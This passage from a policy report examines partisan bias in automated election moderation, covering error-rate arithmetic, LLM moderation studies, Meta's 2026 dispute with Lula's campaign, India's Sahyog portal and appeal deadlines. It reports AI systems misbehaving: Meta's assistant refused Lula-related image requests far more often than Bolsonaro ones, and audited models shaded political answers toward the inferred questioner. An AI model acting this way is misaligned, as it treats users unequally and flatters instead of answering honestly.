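Complaints are also unlikely to be evenly split between parties. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) describes early research on Community Notes, in which contributors were more likely to write notes on posts by supporters of the other party and to label those posts misleading. They also tended to rate notes by their own side as helpful and notes by the other side as unhelpful. If one party has more active supporters, or pays staff to file complaints, reviewers will spend more time on its opponents'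 posts.

Suppose government supporters and opposition supporters each have 10,000 lawful posts, and reviewers wrongly uphold 5% of complaints about lawful posts from either side. If government supporters complain about 4,000 of the opposition's lawful posts, and opposition supporters complain about 1,000 of theirs, the reviewers will wrongly remove 200 opposition posts and 50 pro-government posts. They can truthfully report the same error rate per complaint for both sides, but they will have removed 2% of the opposition's lawful posts and only 0.5% of the other side's. A commission that acts on complaints should therefore measure each side's errors as a share of all its lawful posts, including those nobody complained about.

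*Spiral of Silence* (2025) uses a mathematical model to suggest that even perfectly neutral removal of toxic posts can put a political minority at a disadvantage. Removal changes what other people see and share, which can discourage members of the minority from posting. The result is theoretical, and the size of the effect in a real campaign is unknown.

Finally, some parties depend on social media more than others. Brazil allocates most of its free television time according to the size of parties in Congress. In 2018, Jair Bolsonaro had about eight seconds in each block of presidential advertising, while his rival Geraldo Alckmin had more than five minutes. Bolsonaro campaigned mainly online, and won. Even with equal error rates, a detector could have done much more damage to Bolsonaro's campaign than to Alckmin's, because Alckmin could still reach voters on television.

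### Studies of language models

Many of the dialect results come from older classifiers, which platforms are replacing. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) describes the retirement of Perspective API, a moderation tool that many platforms used, as part of a wider shift to large language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests at Meta by June 2026. Meta told the newspaper that its models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people.

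That average does not rule out a worse result for one side. If human reviewers made 100 mistakes about each of two parties, a 13 per cent improvement would leave 174 mistakes in total, which could be 54 about one party and 120 about the other. The second party would then be worse off than before. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of language models as labellers, recommends checking the errors in each category on a sample with trusted labels instead of relying on average accuracy.

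Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, show how much averages can hide. They gave six open models short descriptions of invented people, called personas, and had the models answer a 62-question political test in character. For each model, they then selected 400 personas with extreme views and had the model judge the same posts and memes as each persona.

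Overall accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, was 80.8 per cent accurate without a persona and averaged 81.3 per cent with one. But the share of statements flagged varied by persona. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 31.5 per cent of 10,000 statements as hate speech with right-wing authoritarian personas and 36.7 per cent with left-wing libertarian ones. Combined with the precision and detection rates that Civelli and colleagues report, these figures imply a false positive rate of about 20 per cent for the right-wing personas and 24 per cent for the left-wing ones.

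They also tested the models on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups such as conservatives or communists. The personas tended to protect their own side. Human labellers had judged all 688 posts hateful, so this test could show which abuse the models missed but not which lawful posts they wrongly flagged. A commission is also unlikely to tell its software to adopt an extremist persona. The experiment is more useful as a warning that a few words in a prompt can change who gets flagged with almost no change in accuracy.

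Models can also treat parties differently without being assigned a persona. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested models with questions about German politics, some of which contained a false claim. The GPT model in the study rejected false claims about the far-right party AfD more strongly than those about other parties, even on subjects it had little knowledge of. The study looked at responses in conversation rather than decisions to remove posts.

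### Swapping the party

The most direct test for such a reaction is to change only the party. A commission would take several hundred lawful posts, make two versions of each with the names, slogans and ballot numbers of different parties, and run both through the software. The commission should use the same prompt and threshold as in the campaign. If the software flags "The Greens have wrecked this town" but passes the same sentence about the Conservatives, the party's name must have caused the difference.

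Researchers have used similar designs. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models identical texts attributed to different authors, either a particular AI model or a person of a particular nationality. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) asked models whether 3,547 statements by American politicians were true, first showing the statement alone and then adding the speaker's name, the party, or both. GPT-4 and Gemini were slightly more accurate when the speaker was named, while adding the party label made accuracy differ between the parties.

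The swap can change whether a post is true. "The Labour candidate voted against the hospital" may be true, and the same sentence about her Conservative opponent may be false, so the software would be right to treat them differently. Opinions, jokes and invitations to rallies are safer to test with. The two names also need to be equally recognisable, because a nickname that everyone knows is not equivalent to a common first name.

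The commission can look only at pairs in which the software flagged one version and not the other, since the rest provide no evidence about bias. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, it flagged only the opposition version 12 times and only the government version 6 times. An unbiased system would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so this would be weak evidence. A split of 40 to 10 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

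The prompt may also affect a model's judgments. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) put three standard political questionnaires to six leading models and collected 30,990 responses. The models leaned left, as in earlier studies, but their answers changed depending on who the person asking claimed to be. A moderation model might likewise behave differently if its prompt mentions a government ministry. The commission could check this by repeating the swap test with different descriptions of the user.

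### Comparing real posts

A swap test cannot find every kind of bias. If a party's supporters write in Welsh or use a lot of irony, the software may wrongly flag their posts for reasons unrelated to the party's name, and it would then flag both versions of a swapped post. The commission therefore also needs to compare false positive rates on real posts from each side.

This requires someone to decide which of the posts were lawful. The most credible choice is a panel with equal numbers of government and opposition supporters, and perhaps some people with no party. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) links gaps in who takes part in crowdsourced moderation to unequal protection from toxic posts. The panel should not see the software's scores or know which posts the software flagged, so the commission has to mix flagged and unflagged posts.

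The commission should also ask panel members whether a post breaks the written rule, rather than whether it should come down, because answers to the second question partly reflect how much members like moderation. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found that even when American Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it taken down. If the two halves of the panel still disagree about some posts, the commission can calculate the rates twice, once with only the posts that both halves consider lawful and once with the disputed posts included. A gap that appears only in the second calculation is a sign that the rule itself is politically contested.

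The number of posts needed depends on how small a difference the commission wants to find. If f₁ and f₂ are the two false positive rates, the usual formula for the number of lawful posts on each side is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. For error rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 1,550 lawful posts per side. The software would wrongly flag about 8 of one side's posts and 23 of the other's.

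A test on 300 posts a side would miss the same gap more than three times in four, so a commission that found no bias this way would give the public little evidence that there was none. Smaller gaps take far more posts to detect. Telling an error rate of 1% from one of 1.2% takes about 43,000 posts a side. The UK pilot may have had very low error rates, and at that level, telling 0.005% from 0.01% would take about 470,000 a side.

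The panel mainly has to judge the flags and does not need to read all 470,000 posts. Almost all campaign posts are lawful, so each side's total is a good estimate of its number of lawful posts. The UK commission had only 147 flags to sort in its pilot, and it is unclear whether it ever counted them by party.

The commission should test each distinct video or text once and report the number of copies separately, because counting every copy can badly distort the calculation. If 200 people share one opposition joke and the software wrongly flags it every time, the 200 flags are evidence of only one mistake. The commission should also calculate a separate error rate for each smaller party, because an average for "the opposition" could hide a very high rate for one of them.

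### When unequal removals are not bias

The most important objection to accusations of partisan moderation is that one side may break the rules more often. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., Nature, 2024) examined 9,000 Twitter users who were politically active before the 2020 US election. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half a hashtag supporting Joe Biden. By summer 2021, Twitter had suspended the Trump supporters 4.4 times as often.

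But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was still true when Mosleh and colleagues used quality ratings from ordinary people of both parties instead of professional fact-checkers, and even when they used only Republicans' ratings. They found a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. A platform that punished such sharing without regard to politics would therefore still have punished more conservatives.

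Suppose each side publishes 10,000 posts, of which 100 from the government side and 400 from the opposition break a fair rule. For both sides, the software catches 90% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Government | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts flagged | 90 | 360 |
| Lawful posts flagged | 99 | 96 |
| All flags | 189 | 456 |
| Precision | 48% | 79% |

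The opposition could complain that it receives 2.4 times as many flags as the government side, and the government side could complain that more than half of its own flags are wrong. Both numbers would be accurate, even though the software wrongly flags the same share of each side's lawful posts. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that an imperfect classifier cannot have the same precision, false positive rate and detection rate for two groups with different base rates. A commission therefore has to choose its main measure before the campaign, or each party will choose the one that suits it. The false positive rate is the best choice for protecting lawful speech, because it measures the risk to people who have followed the rules.

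The finding by Mosleh and colleagues is a good reason not to treat a difference in total removals as proof of bias. It does not justify a difference in false positive rates, because a lawful post is no less lawful when other people on the same side break the rules. Nor does it prove that Twitter was neutral. The data do not show why Twitter suspended each account, so the company could have punished real violations and also made more mistakes about conservatives.

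The study also rated the quality of news sites, not the legality of posts. In most democracies people may lawfully share articles from low-quality news sites, so a state could not use the finding to justify removing such posts. The asymmetry may also differ for deepfakes, or in a country where the governing party spreads most of the false stories.

Haimson and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed American social media users and found that conservatives, transgender people and Black people all reported more removals than others. Conservatives' removed content often broke the platforms' rules, while transgender and Black users often lost posts about their identity or about racism that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The survey relied on users' accounts of their own posts, but it suggests that similar removal totals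 can reflect good enforcement for one group and bad enforcement for another.

### Lula's campaign against Meta

In October 2026, during a presidential election, Brazil's electoral court had to deal with an accusation of this kind with very little of the data it needed. The complaint came from the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking re-election against Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair Bolsonaro's son. Meta ran all the software involved.

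The dispute, which was separate from Meta's removal of posts under the AI blackout, began ten days before the first round, when Meta restricted the account that Lula's campaign used to buy advertisements (Luiz, 2026, *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*). On 10 October, the campaign told the court that Meta's algorithms favoured Bolsonaro. According to Wallace, its evidence included restrictions on sharing some of Lula's posts and a mistake by Meta's automatic translation, which had turned "Flávio, future prisoner!!" into "Flávio future president!!"

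The same day, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to say whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in some places. He noted that the events took place in an environment only Meta controls (Richter, 2026, *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula*).

Journalists soon ran a rough swap test of their own. On 13 and 14 October, the fact-checking project Comprova asked Meta's AI assistant on WhatsApp to make campaign images. According to Projeto Comprova's *Meta AI gerou imagem com o nome de Flávio* (2026), the assistant made one for "Flávio", with no surname given, but refused the same request for Lula. Meta said it had blocked images of candidates to comply with Brazilian election rules and was now extending the block to first names and ballot numbers. When Comprova repeated the test later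 on 14 October, the assistant refused both requests.

The explanation is plausible because "Lula" is a famous nickname that a filter can easily recognise, while "Flávio" is an ordinary first name. But the effect was large. Meta's own data showed that the assistant had refused 98.1 per cent of requests for images connected with Lula and 24.7 per cent of those supporting Bolsonaro, according to Macia (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas*. Meta's policy was to refuse all such requests, so the roughly 75 per cent of Bolsonaro requests and 2 per cent of Lula requests that the assistant let through were false negatives. As a result, Bolsonaro's supporters had a free design tool that Lula's largely lacked. These figures cover only image requests and do not measure how often Meta wrongly restricted either candidate's posts.

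On 15 October, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Gomes (2026) reports in *Meta admite falhas na campanha de Lula, mas nega interferência nas eleições* that Meta admitted technical faults but denied interfering in the election, and said faults had also affected Bolsonaro. Wallace adds that Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that the company had restricted Lula's accounts more than Bolsonaro's.

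The electoral prosecutor's office argued that Meta's errors varied by candidate and that this undermined the company's explanation that they were technical. But a technical error can also favour one candidate. For example, a filter that recognises one candidate's name and misses the other's always helps the same person. Meta could have been telling the truth about its intentions while its systems treated the candidates very differently. For voters and candidates, the size of that difference matters more than whether anyone at Meta intended it.

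Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.8 per cent of the valid votes. On 10 November, the court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais (about $1.5 million, or about four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue) for failing to comply properly with court orders. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026) reports that the justices found Meta had missed deadlines and supplied incomplete information, and that Meta had also replaced the court's deadlines with its own and filed some reports in English.

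The court did not find that Meta had favoured anyone on purpose. Bellizze said such a finding would require strong proof of intent, which would have to be established in other proceedings. He accepted that Meta had taken steps to narrow the gap in image requests, but said it had not shown that it treated the candidates identically. The judges kept the technical documents on Meta's algorithms sealed. Lula's campaign may read but not copy some of the other files at the court, and it may not see those containing trade secrets.

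So Lula's campaign could not prove that Meta had favoured his opponent, nor could Bolsonaro's campaign prove its own complaint. Meta could not prove that it had been fair to either. To settle the matter, an outside reviewer would have needed the number of lawful posts from each campaign, every restriction with the reason for it, and the number of restrictions that Meta later reversed.

The case also shows that accidental errors do not always favour people in office. The main complainant was a sitting president, who could not stop a private company's software from restricting his advertising account. But he got a judge's attention within a day, which few local candidates could expect.

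Meta had similar trouble in the United States on 17 October, when it suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, according to Wallace, and the next day said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. If the first explanation was right, there is another accidental source of skew, because a filter that treats sudden bursts of activity as suspicious will flag protest movements on the days that matter most to them.

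The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, responded to both cases on 20 October. Its co-chairs said that Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's advertising accounts and should have passed the case to expert reviewers. They also asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which guarantees human review before the company acts against important civic accounts. After Brazil's 2022 election, the board had asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its election work. Four years later, Meta still reported mostly totals, such as the number of accounts it had removed.

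Even full data might not have settled the dispute over the advertising account, because a presidential campaign has too few such accounts to compare restriction rates. A swap test could still have worked. Meta could have taken the records of Lula's account, replaced his campaign's names, slogans and ballot number with those of Bolsonaro's, and checked whether its fraud software imposed the same restriction.

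## Human review, notice and appeal before polling day

Even software that treats every party alike will flag some lawful posts. A reviewer can catch the mistake before the post comes down, and an appeal can reverse it afterwards. Both safeguards depend heavily on time, because a reversal after the polls close is of little use to a campaign.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a detector flags a 12-second clip in which a mayor seems to announce that she will close the town's hospital. An analyst has to decide whether to ask the platform to remove it. If the analyst's screen shows only the clip and the detector's score of 0.94, the analyst can do little except trust the score.

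The analyst first needs the context, because the clip may come from a three-minute sketch or from an account whose name makes the joke obvious. Someone who speaks the local dialect may notice at once that the mayor would never talk that way.

The analyst also has to know the rule, which may forbid only fakes presented as genuine. Checking takes time because the analyst may need half an hour to find the original video, and the mayor's office may not answer the phone.

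Finally, the analyst must be free to disagree with the software. An authority can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. If approving a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation to a supervisor, a tired analyst will approve more flags. Analysts will also approve more flags if managers judge their work by the number of removals.

An authority can test whether its reviewers use their own judgment by adding 50 genuine clips with falsely high scores to the queue and counting how many of those flags the reviewers reject. If they approve 40, they are mostly just accepting the score. The UK pilot's analysts clearly used their own judgment, since they took no action on 137 of 147 flags.

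### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments on the screen showed that it was wrong.

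Expertise gives reviewers only partial protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

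Hiding the software's score from reviewers would avoid this problem but would also deprive them of useful information. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, found that people who saw a detector's prediction were more accurate than people without it or the detector alone, but that wrong predictions often made them less accurate. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record a verdict before seeing the score, then decide whether to change it.

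People do not inevitably defer to algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than to follow the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. This effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

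None of these experiments involved election officials judging campaign posts, so the percentages may not apply to them. The Dutch result about stereotypes is still concerning, because a reviewer who distrusts one party might accept flags against it too easily. Pairing reviewers with different politics would help catch this.

### How many reviewers a deadline requires

A deadline limits how long each review can take. Suppose reviewers spend 150 minutes of every three hours on actual reviewing. If F flags arrive in three hours and each takes m minutes, the number of reviewers on duty must be at least:

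R = F × m / 150

| Flags in three hours | 30 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 1,250 | 5 | 84 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 17 | 334 | 1,000 |

The middle row shows what an authority would face if it scanned a million posts a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, with the flags spread evenly over 24 hours. The bottom row assumes half of the day's flags arrive in one evening, which could easily happen after a televised debate.

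Reviewing the flags in the middle row at ten minutes each would take 84 people on duty day and night, or more than 250 employees in three shifts. At 30 seconds each, it would take only five people on duty. An authority that combines a short deadline with a low threshold will therefore be tempted to rush its reviews. The UK pilot had fewer than two flags a day, so its analysts could have spent an hour on each.

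### India's three-hour rule

In the spring of 2026, India held elections in Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry. The national election commission had first called for unlawful deepfakes to be removed within three hours in a May 2024 advisory to political parties. According to *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (Waghre, 2026), the advisory did not specify how anyone should be notified or define what counted as notice.

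By 2026, the Election Commission of India was applying the three-hour limit to platforms. In its press note of 19 April, *General Elections and bye-elections 2026* (2026), it said that misleading or unlawful AI content "shall be acted upon within 3 hours" after a platform is notified. The national IT rules already had a similar limit for court orders and official notices. That limit had replaced a 36-hour one on 20 February 2026.

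The commission also said in its press note that, since 15 March, more than 11,000 posts had been "identified and acted upon including removal of content, FIR, clarifications and rebuttals". An FIR, or first information report, is the document that opens a police investigation. Telangana Today's *11,000 posts removed as ECI flags AI-generated election content* (2026) reported that all of the posts had been removed, but a rebuttal normally leaves the post online, and the commission did not say how many posts received each response.

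It also did not say how many of the posts involved AI. The categories it listed were breaches of its campaign code, posts that disrupted or might disrupt law and order, and "false narratives" about the polling process or machinery. A rumour about a voting machine would count even if someone typed it without AI, and a true report of a broken machine might count if an official misjudged it.

The Election Commission of India credited the monitoring to state IT officers and mentioned no detection software. Spread evenly over the 36 days, 11,000 posts come to about 38 every three hours (top row of the workload table). A small team could review that many properly, but the officers must also have looked at posts they left alone, and the press note gives no number for those.

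The public can report breaches of the campaign code through an app called cVIGIL. In the same period, the commission received 323,099 complaints, nearly 9,000 a day, and said that officials had resolved about 96 per cent within 100 minutes. The complaints covered more than social media, and "resolved" could mean that officials upheld a complaint or dismissed it.

It is therefore unclear whether a classifier found any of the 11,000 posts, what threshold it used, or how many of the posts were lawful. The evidence for automation is better for the steps after an official has made a decision. A government portal sends removal notices electronically, and The Wire, an Indian news site, reports that India is one of the few countries where Facebook and Instagram can automatically restrict content at scale to comply with local law. If Meta uses this feature for election notices, an official's mistake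 could take effect without anyone at the company looking at the post.

The time limits also favour removal. A platform has three hours to obey a government notice but seven days to resolve a user's complaint, according to the legal publisher Chambers. If a candidate in Tamil Nadu had complained on 19 April about a wrongful removal, the platform could have waited until 26 April to answer, three days after the state voted.

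### The Sahyog portal

Indian authorities send many removal notices through Sahyog, a portal that the Ministry of Home Affairs launched in October 2024. It connects ministries, state governments and police forces directly to platforms. Its legal basis is Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, under which a platform can lose its protection from liability for a user's post if it leaves the post up after an official notice that someone is using it for an unlawful act.

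The Wire (2026) obtained the government's manual for platforms. The manual lists the portal's "stakeholders" as government bodies, their authorised agencies and the platforms, but not the people who wrote the posts. It provides no way to notify those people and no independent review before a removal.

A platform can ask for more evidence or explain why it will not comply. The officer who sent the notice then decides whether the explanation is good enough. If the officer rejects it and the platform still refuses, the same officer can demand a formal justification and decide whether to accept that too.

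A second manual, for the agencies that send notices, describes a fairly easy process for sending them. The Wire (2026) reports that officers can upload many web addresses at once and choose reasons from a list, while supporting evidence is optional. If a platform has not responded after 36 hours, the portal issues a demand for an explanation. Twelve hours later, the officer can upload a police report. The government wrote these steps before it cut the time limit for removal to three hours.

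A list of standard reasons can help officers remember to cite a law. But ticking "misinformation" doesn't show a satirist which sentence was false, or that the officer watched the whole video.

Notices to X give some idea of how officials used these powers in an earlier campaign, before Sahyog existed. According to Scroll, the home ministry's cybercrime centre sent X 91 notices covering more than 1,100 web addresses between March 2024 and November 2025. At least 761 of those addresses were in notices sent during the general election in April and May 2024, and the notices cited election law for only 198 of them. The content at the other addresses may still have been unlawful, but an election commission reviewing its own campaign rules would have no record of it.

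An author may still hear about a notice if the platform chooses to pass it on. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes how X told a freelance journalist, Sachin Gupta, that police in two districts wanted his posts removed. One post showed a Hindu activist announcing a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other showed pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that police inspectors had sent both notices without their superiors' knowledge.

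If he is right, the notices seem to conflict with the IT rules. Since November 2025, the rules have allowed the police to issue such notices only through specially authorised officers of at least deputy inspector general rank, several levels above an inspector. A senior officer may have approved the notices, with the inspectors only forwarding them. The rules also require a senior official to review all notices once a month. These reviews may reveal a pattern of misuse, but they are too slow to restore a post during a campaign.

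### X Corp's case

X Corp challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court in 2025. Section 69A of the same Act already provided a procedure for blocking content, in which a committee of senior officials examines a request and the platform can respond. X argues that only Section 69A allows officials to order blocking and that Section 79(3)(b) merely describes when a platform loses its legal protection. In its petition, *X v. Union of India Writ Petition 7405 of 2025* (2025), X complains that the IT ministry told central ministries, state governments and "countless local police officers" that they could bypass the older procedure, and gave them template orders to fill in.

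Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case on 24 September 2025. He called Sahyog "an instrument of public good" and said that social media could not be left in a state of "anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. X appealed and told the court that it had received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641 (91 per cent), BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate* reports.

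X cited its high compliance rate to show that it respects Indian law. The rate does not show that the requests were justified, because a platform risks liability only if it refuses, and the person who wrote the post is not there to object.

On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court of India suspended the appeal and three related cases while it considers the government's request to hear all four itself (*Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors*, 2026). The order does not suspend the portal, so officials can keep sending notices. The suspension was still in force on 11 September, when the Bombay High Court postponed two of the cases indefinitely, according to Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*.

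The government has a reasonable argument for a single hearing. Its petition, as summarised in The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, points out that the Karnataka and Bombay high courts drew opposite conclusions from the same 2015 Supreme Court judgment. Platforms and users would benefit from one nationwide answer. The newsletter objects that the two courts were examining different rules. The Bombay court struck down a rule about content that a government fact-checking unit identified as false, while the Karnataka court upheld the procedure for sending removal notices.

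The government appealed to the Supreme Court against the Bombay judgment in December 2024, and the court did not formally notify the other side until March 2026. Several state elections could take place before the court decides whether Sahyog is lawful.

Authors have had trouble joining the dispute. DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, asked to take part in X's original case, but Nagaprasanna refused. DigiPub's appeal against that refusal is one of the four suspended cases. The comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought two of the others.

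An individual can also sue over a decision. Kumar Nayan, the satirist behind the X account "Nehr Who", went to the Delhi High Court after the account was blocked. On 10 September 2026, the court asked the government for its position (Thapliyal, 2026, *Delhi High Court Seeks Centre's Stand On 'Nehr Who' Plea Challenging Blocking*). So an Indian author can eventually get a hearing, but only after losing the post or account, and only if they have the money and patience for a lawsuit.

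### Brazil's judges

When a party or candidate petitions Brazil's electoral court about a particular post, one judge can order its removal immediately. The full court then confirms or reverses the order.

On 13 June 2026, Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy who supports President Lula, posted a video on Instagram that appeared to be AI-made. It showed Lula's team beating Flávio Bolsonaro's at football, with a caption that linked Bolsonaro's side to militias and organised crime. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party said the video had about 30,600 views and asked the court to remove it. The party also wanted platforms to block copies automatically by their digital fingerprints.

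The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação Nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) explains why Justice André Mendonça gave Instagram 24 hours to remove the post and told Farias not to publish it again without a clear AI label. He accepted that politicians may use satire and football metaphors, but thought the images were realistic enough to confuse some viewers, because people watch short videos quickly and without context.

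Mendonça refused to order fingerprint blocking or a general search for copies. He said such measures could affect journalism, legitimate criticism and debate about the case itself. On 14 August, the full court unanimously confirmed his order. One justice, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, agreed with the result for another reason. He considered the missing label unlawful whether or not the video could mislead anyone.

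This procedure has advantages over a notice through Sahyog. Farias knew who had complained, which judge had ruled, what was wrong with the post and how he could lawfully publish it again. Other judges had to examine the order, which covered one post.

But the evidence was weak. Mendonça relied on a preliminary look at the video and mentioned no detection software or expert opinion in the ruling. It also seems doubtful that many voters believed Lula and Bolsonaro had played each other at football. An order to add a label might have been enough.

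The full court ruled 62 days after Farias posted the video. The ruling does not give the date of Mendonça's order, so it is unclear how much of that time Farias spent waiting for the review. A two-month gap matters less in June than in October, when the court had to rule between the two rounds of the presidential election.

On 8 October, Tarde's *Flávio Bolsonaro terá que apagar posts contra Lula por ordem do TSE* (2026) reported that Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) had told Flávio Bolsonaro to delete three posts about Lula. The next day, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda retirar do ar publicações de Lula, Janja e deputados* (2026) reported an order to remove posts in which Lula, his wife Janja and several deputies criticised Bolsonaro. That order took effect immediately, before the full court had reviewed it. The runoff was 16 days away, and it is unclear whether the review took place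 before then.

The October orders at least show that the court was willing to rule against both a sitting president and his challenger. Determining whether it treated the two campaigns equally would require comparing all the petitions from both sides.

Judges can handle only a limited number of petitions, and a party with good lawyers will file more of them. The procedure also does not cover posts that a platform removes on its own. When Instagram blocked Marcelo Moutinho's post about his 1989 diary, he had no petition to answer and no judge's order to appeal.

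### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, gives authors more rights on paper. Article 9 sets out what an order from a court or public authority must contain. The order has to:

- cite the legal basis and explain why the content is illegal
- identify the authority that issued it
- say exactly where the content is, for example with a web address
- explain how the platform and the author can challenge it

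The order must not cover a wider territory than necessary. The platform must tell the author about the order, usually by the time it removes the post. The Act does not itself give an election commission the power to order removals, so the commission needs a basis in other EU or national law.

The Act also covers cases like Ireland's, where officials asked platforms to act and the platforms applied their own rules. Under Article 17, the platform must give the post's author its reasons and say whether it used automated tools to find the post or make the decision. Where relevant, it must also say whether it acted on a formal notice. But it has to name the sender only where strictly necessary, so the author might learn that someone reported the post without learning that the sender was a public official.

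The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's decisions on complaints, and it may not rely on software alone. This rule would not prevent automation bias, since a supervisor can still accept everything the software recommends.

The platform's own complaint process has no fixed deadline. If the complaint fails, the author can go to a certified outside body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform. Election guidelines, such as those the European Commission drafted in November 2026, can encourage large platforms to work faster but cannot change the Act's 90-day limit. An author who wants to challenge an official order has to use the courts, whose speed varies by country.

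### Five days before the vote

Suppose a candidate posts a lawful video about hospital closures on a Tuesday morning, exactly five days before the polls open on Sunday. The platform wrongly removes it straight away, and she appeals immediately. The table shows what she would lose, depending on how long she waits.

The last column assumes that a post's audience halves every day, so 16 of every 31 views before the vote would come on the first day, eight on the second, and so on. It also assumes that the post resumes this decline when it returns.

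| Time to a decision | When the video returns | Campaign days lost | Expected views lost before the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Wednesday, four days before the vote | 1 of 5 | 52% |
| 3 days | Friday, two days before the vote | 3 of 5 | 90% |
| 7 days, India's limit for a user's complaint | Two days after the vote | All | 100% |
| 10 days | Five days after the vote | All | 100% |
| 90 days, the normal EU limit for an outside body | 85 days after the vote | All | 100% |

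People usually see a post soon after it appears, so someone whose post is removed can lose half her audience even if her appeal takes only a day. If it takes three days, she keeps only a tenth of her views. The one-day figure is an assumption. A video that spreads slowly would lose less, and a reply to the previous night's debate could lose even more.

The calculation also assumes that she learns of the removal immediately. If nobody tells her for two days, a one-day appeal ends no sooner than a three-day appeal with immediate notice. Prompt notice therefore helps as much as a faster judge, and it takes very little to provide.

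### A minimum procedure

When an authority requests or orders a removal, it should send the post's author a notice through the platform. The notice should identify the post, quote the rule, explain what in the post breaks it, and state whether software flagged the post. The legal requirement that a removal be necessary is hard to meet without this explanation, because an official who cannot say what harm the post would do has probably not considered whether removing it is necessary.

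One human official should be responsible for the decision, and the notice should name that person. If officials have good reason to fear harassment during a tense campaign, the notice could instead give an identification number that a court can match to a name.

Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal. The post's author needs a chance to send evidence, such as the original file or the full version of a shortened clip. A one-day limit for deciding the appeal can leave perhaps 12 hours for this, whereas Brzeziński received three hours' notice in Poland. Two days may be acceptable early in a campaign. In the last week, the limit should be one day, and the post should return automatically if the tribunal misses it, unless a judge extends the removal with written reasons.

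Platforms tend to show older posts to fewer people, so a restored post should appear as new and be eligible for recommendation, rather than just being available again at its old link. If the authority has publicly called a genuine recording fake, it should withdraw the claim just as prominently.

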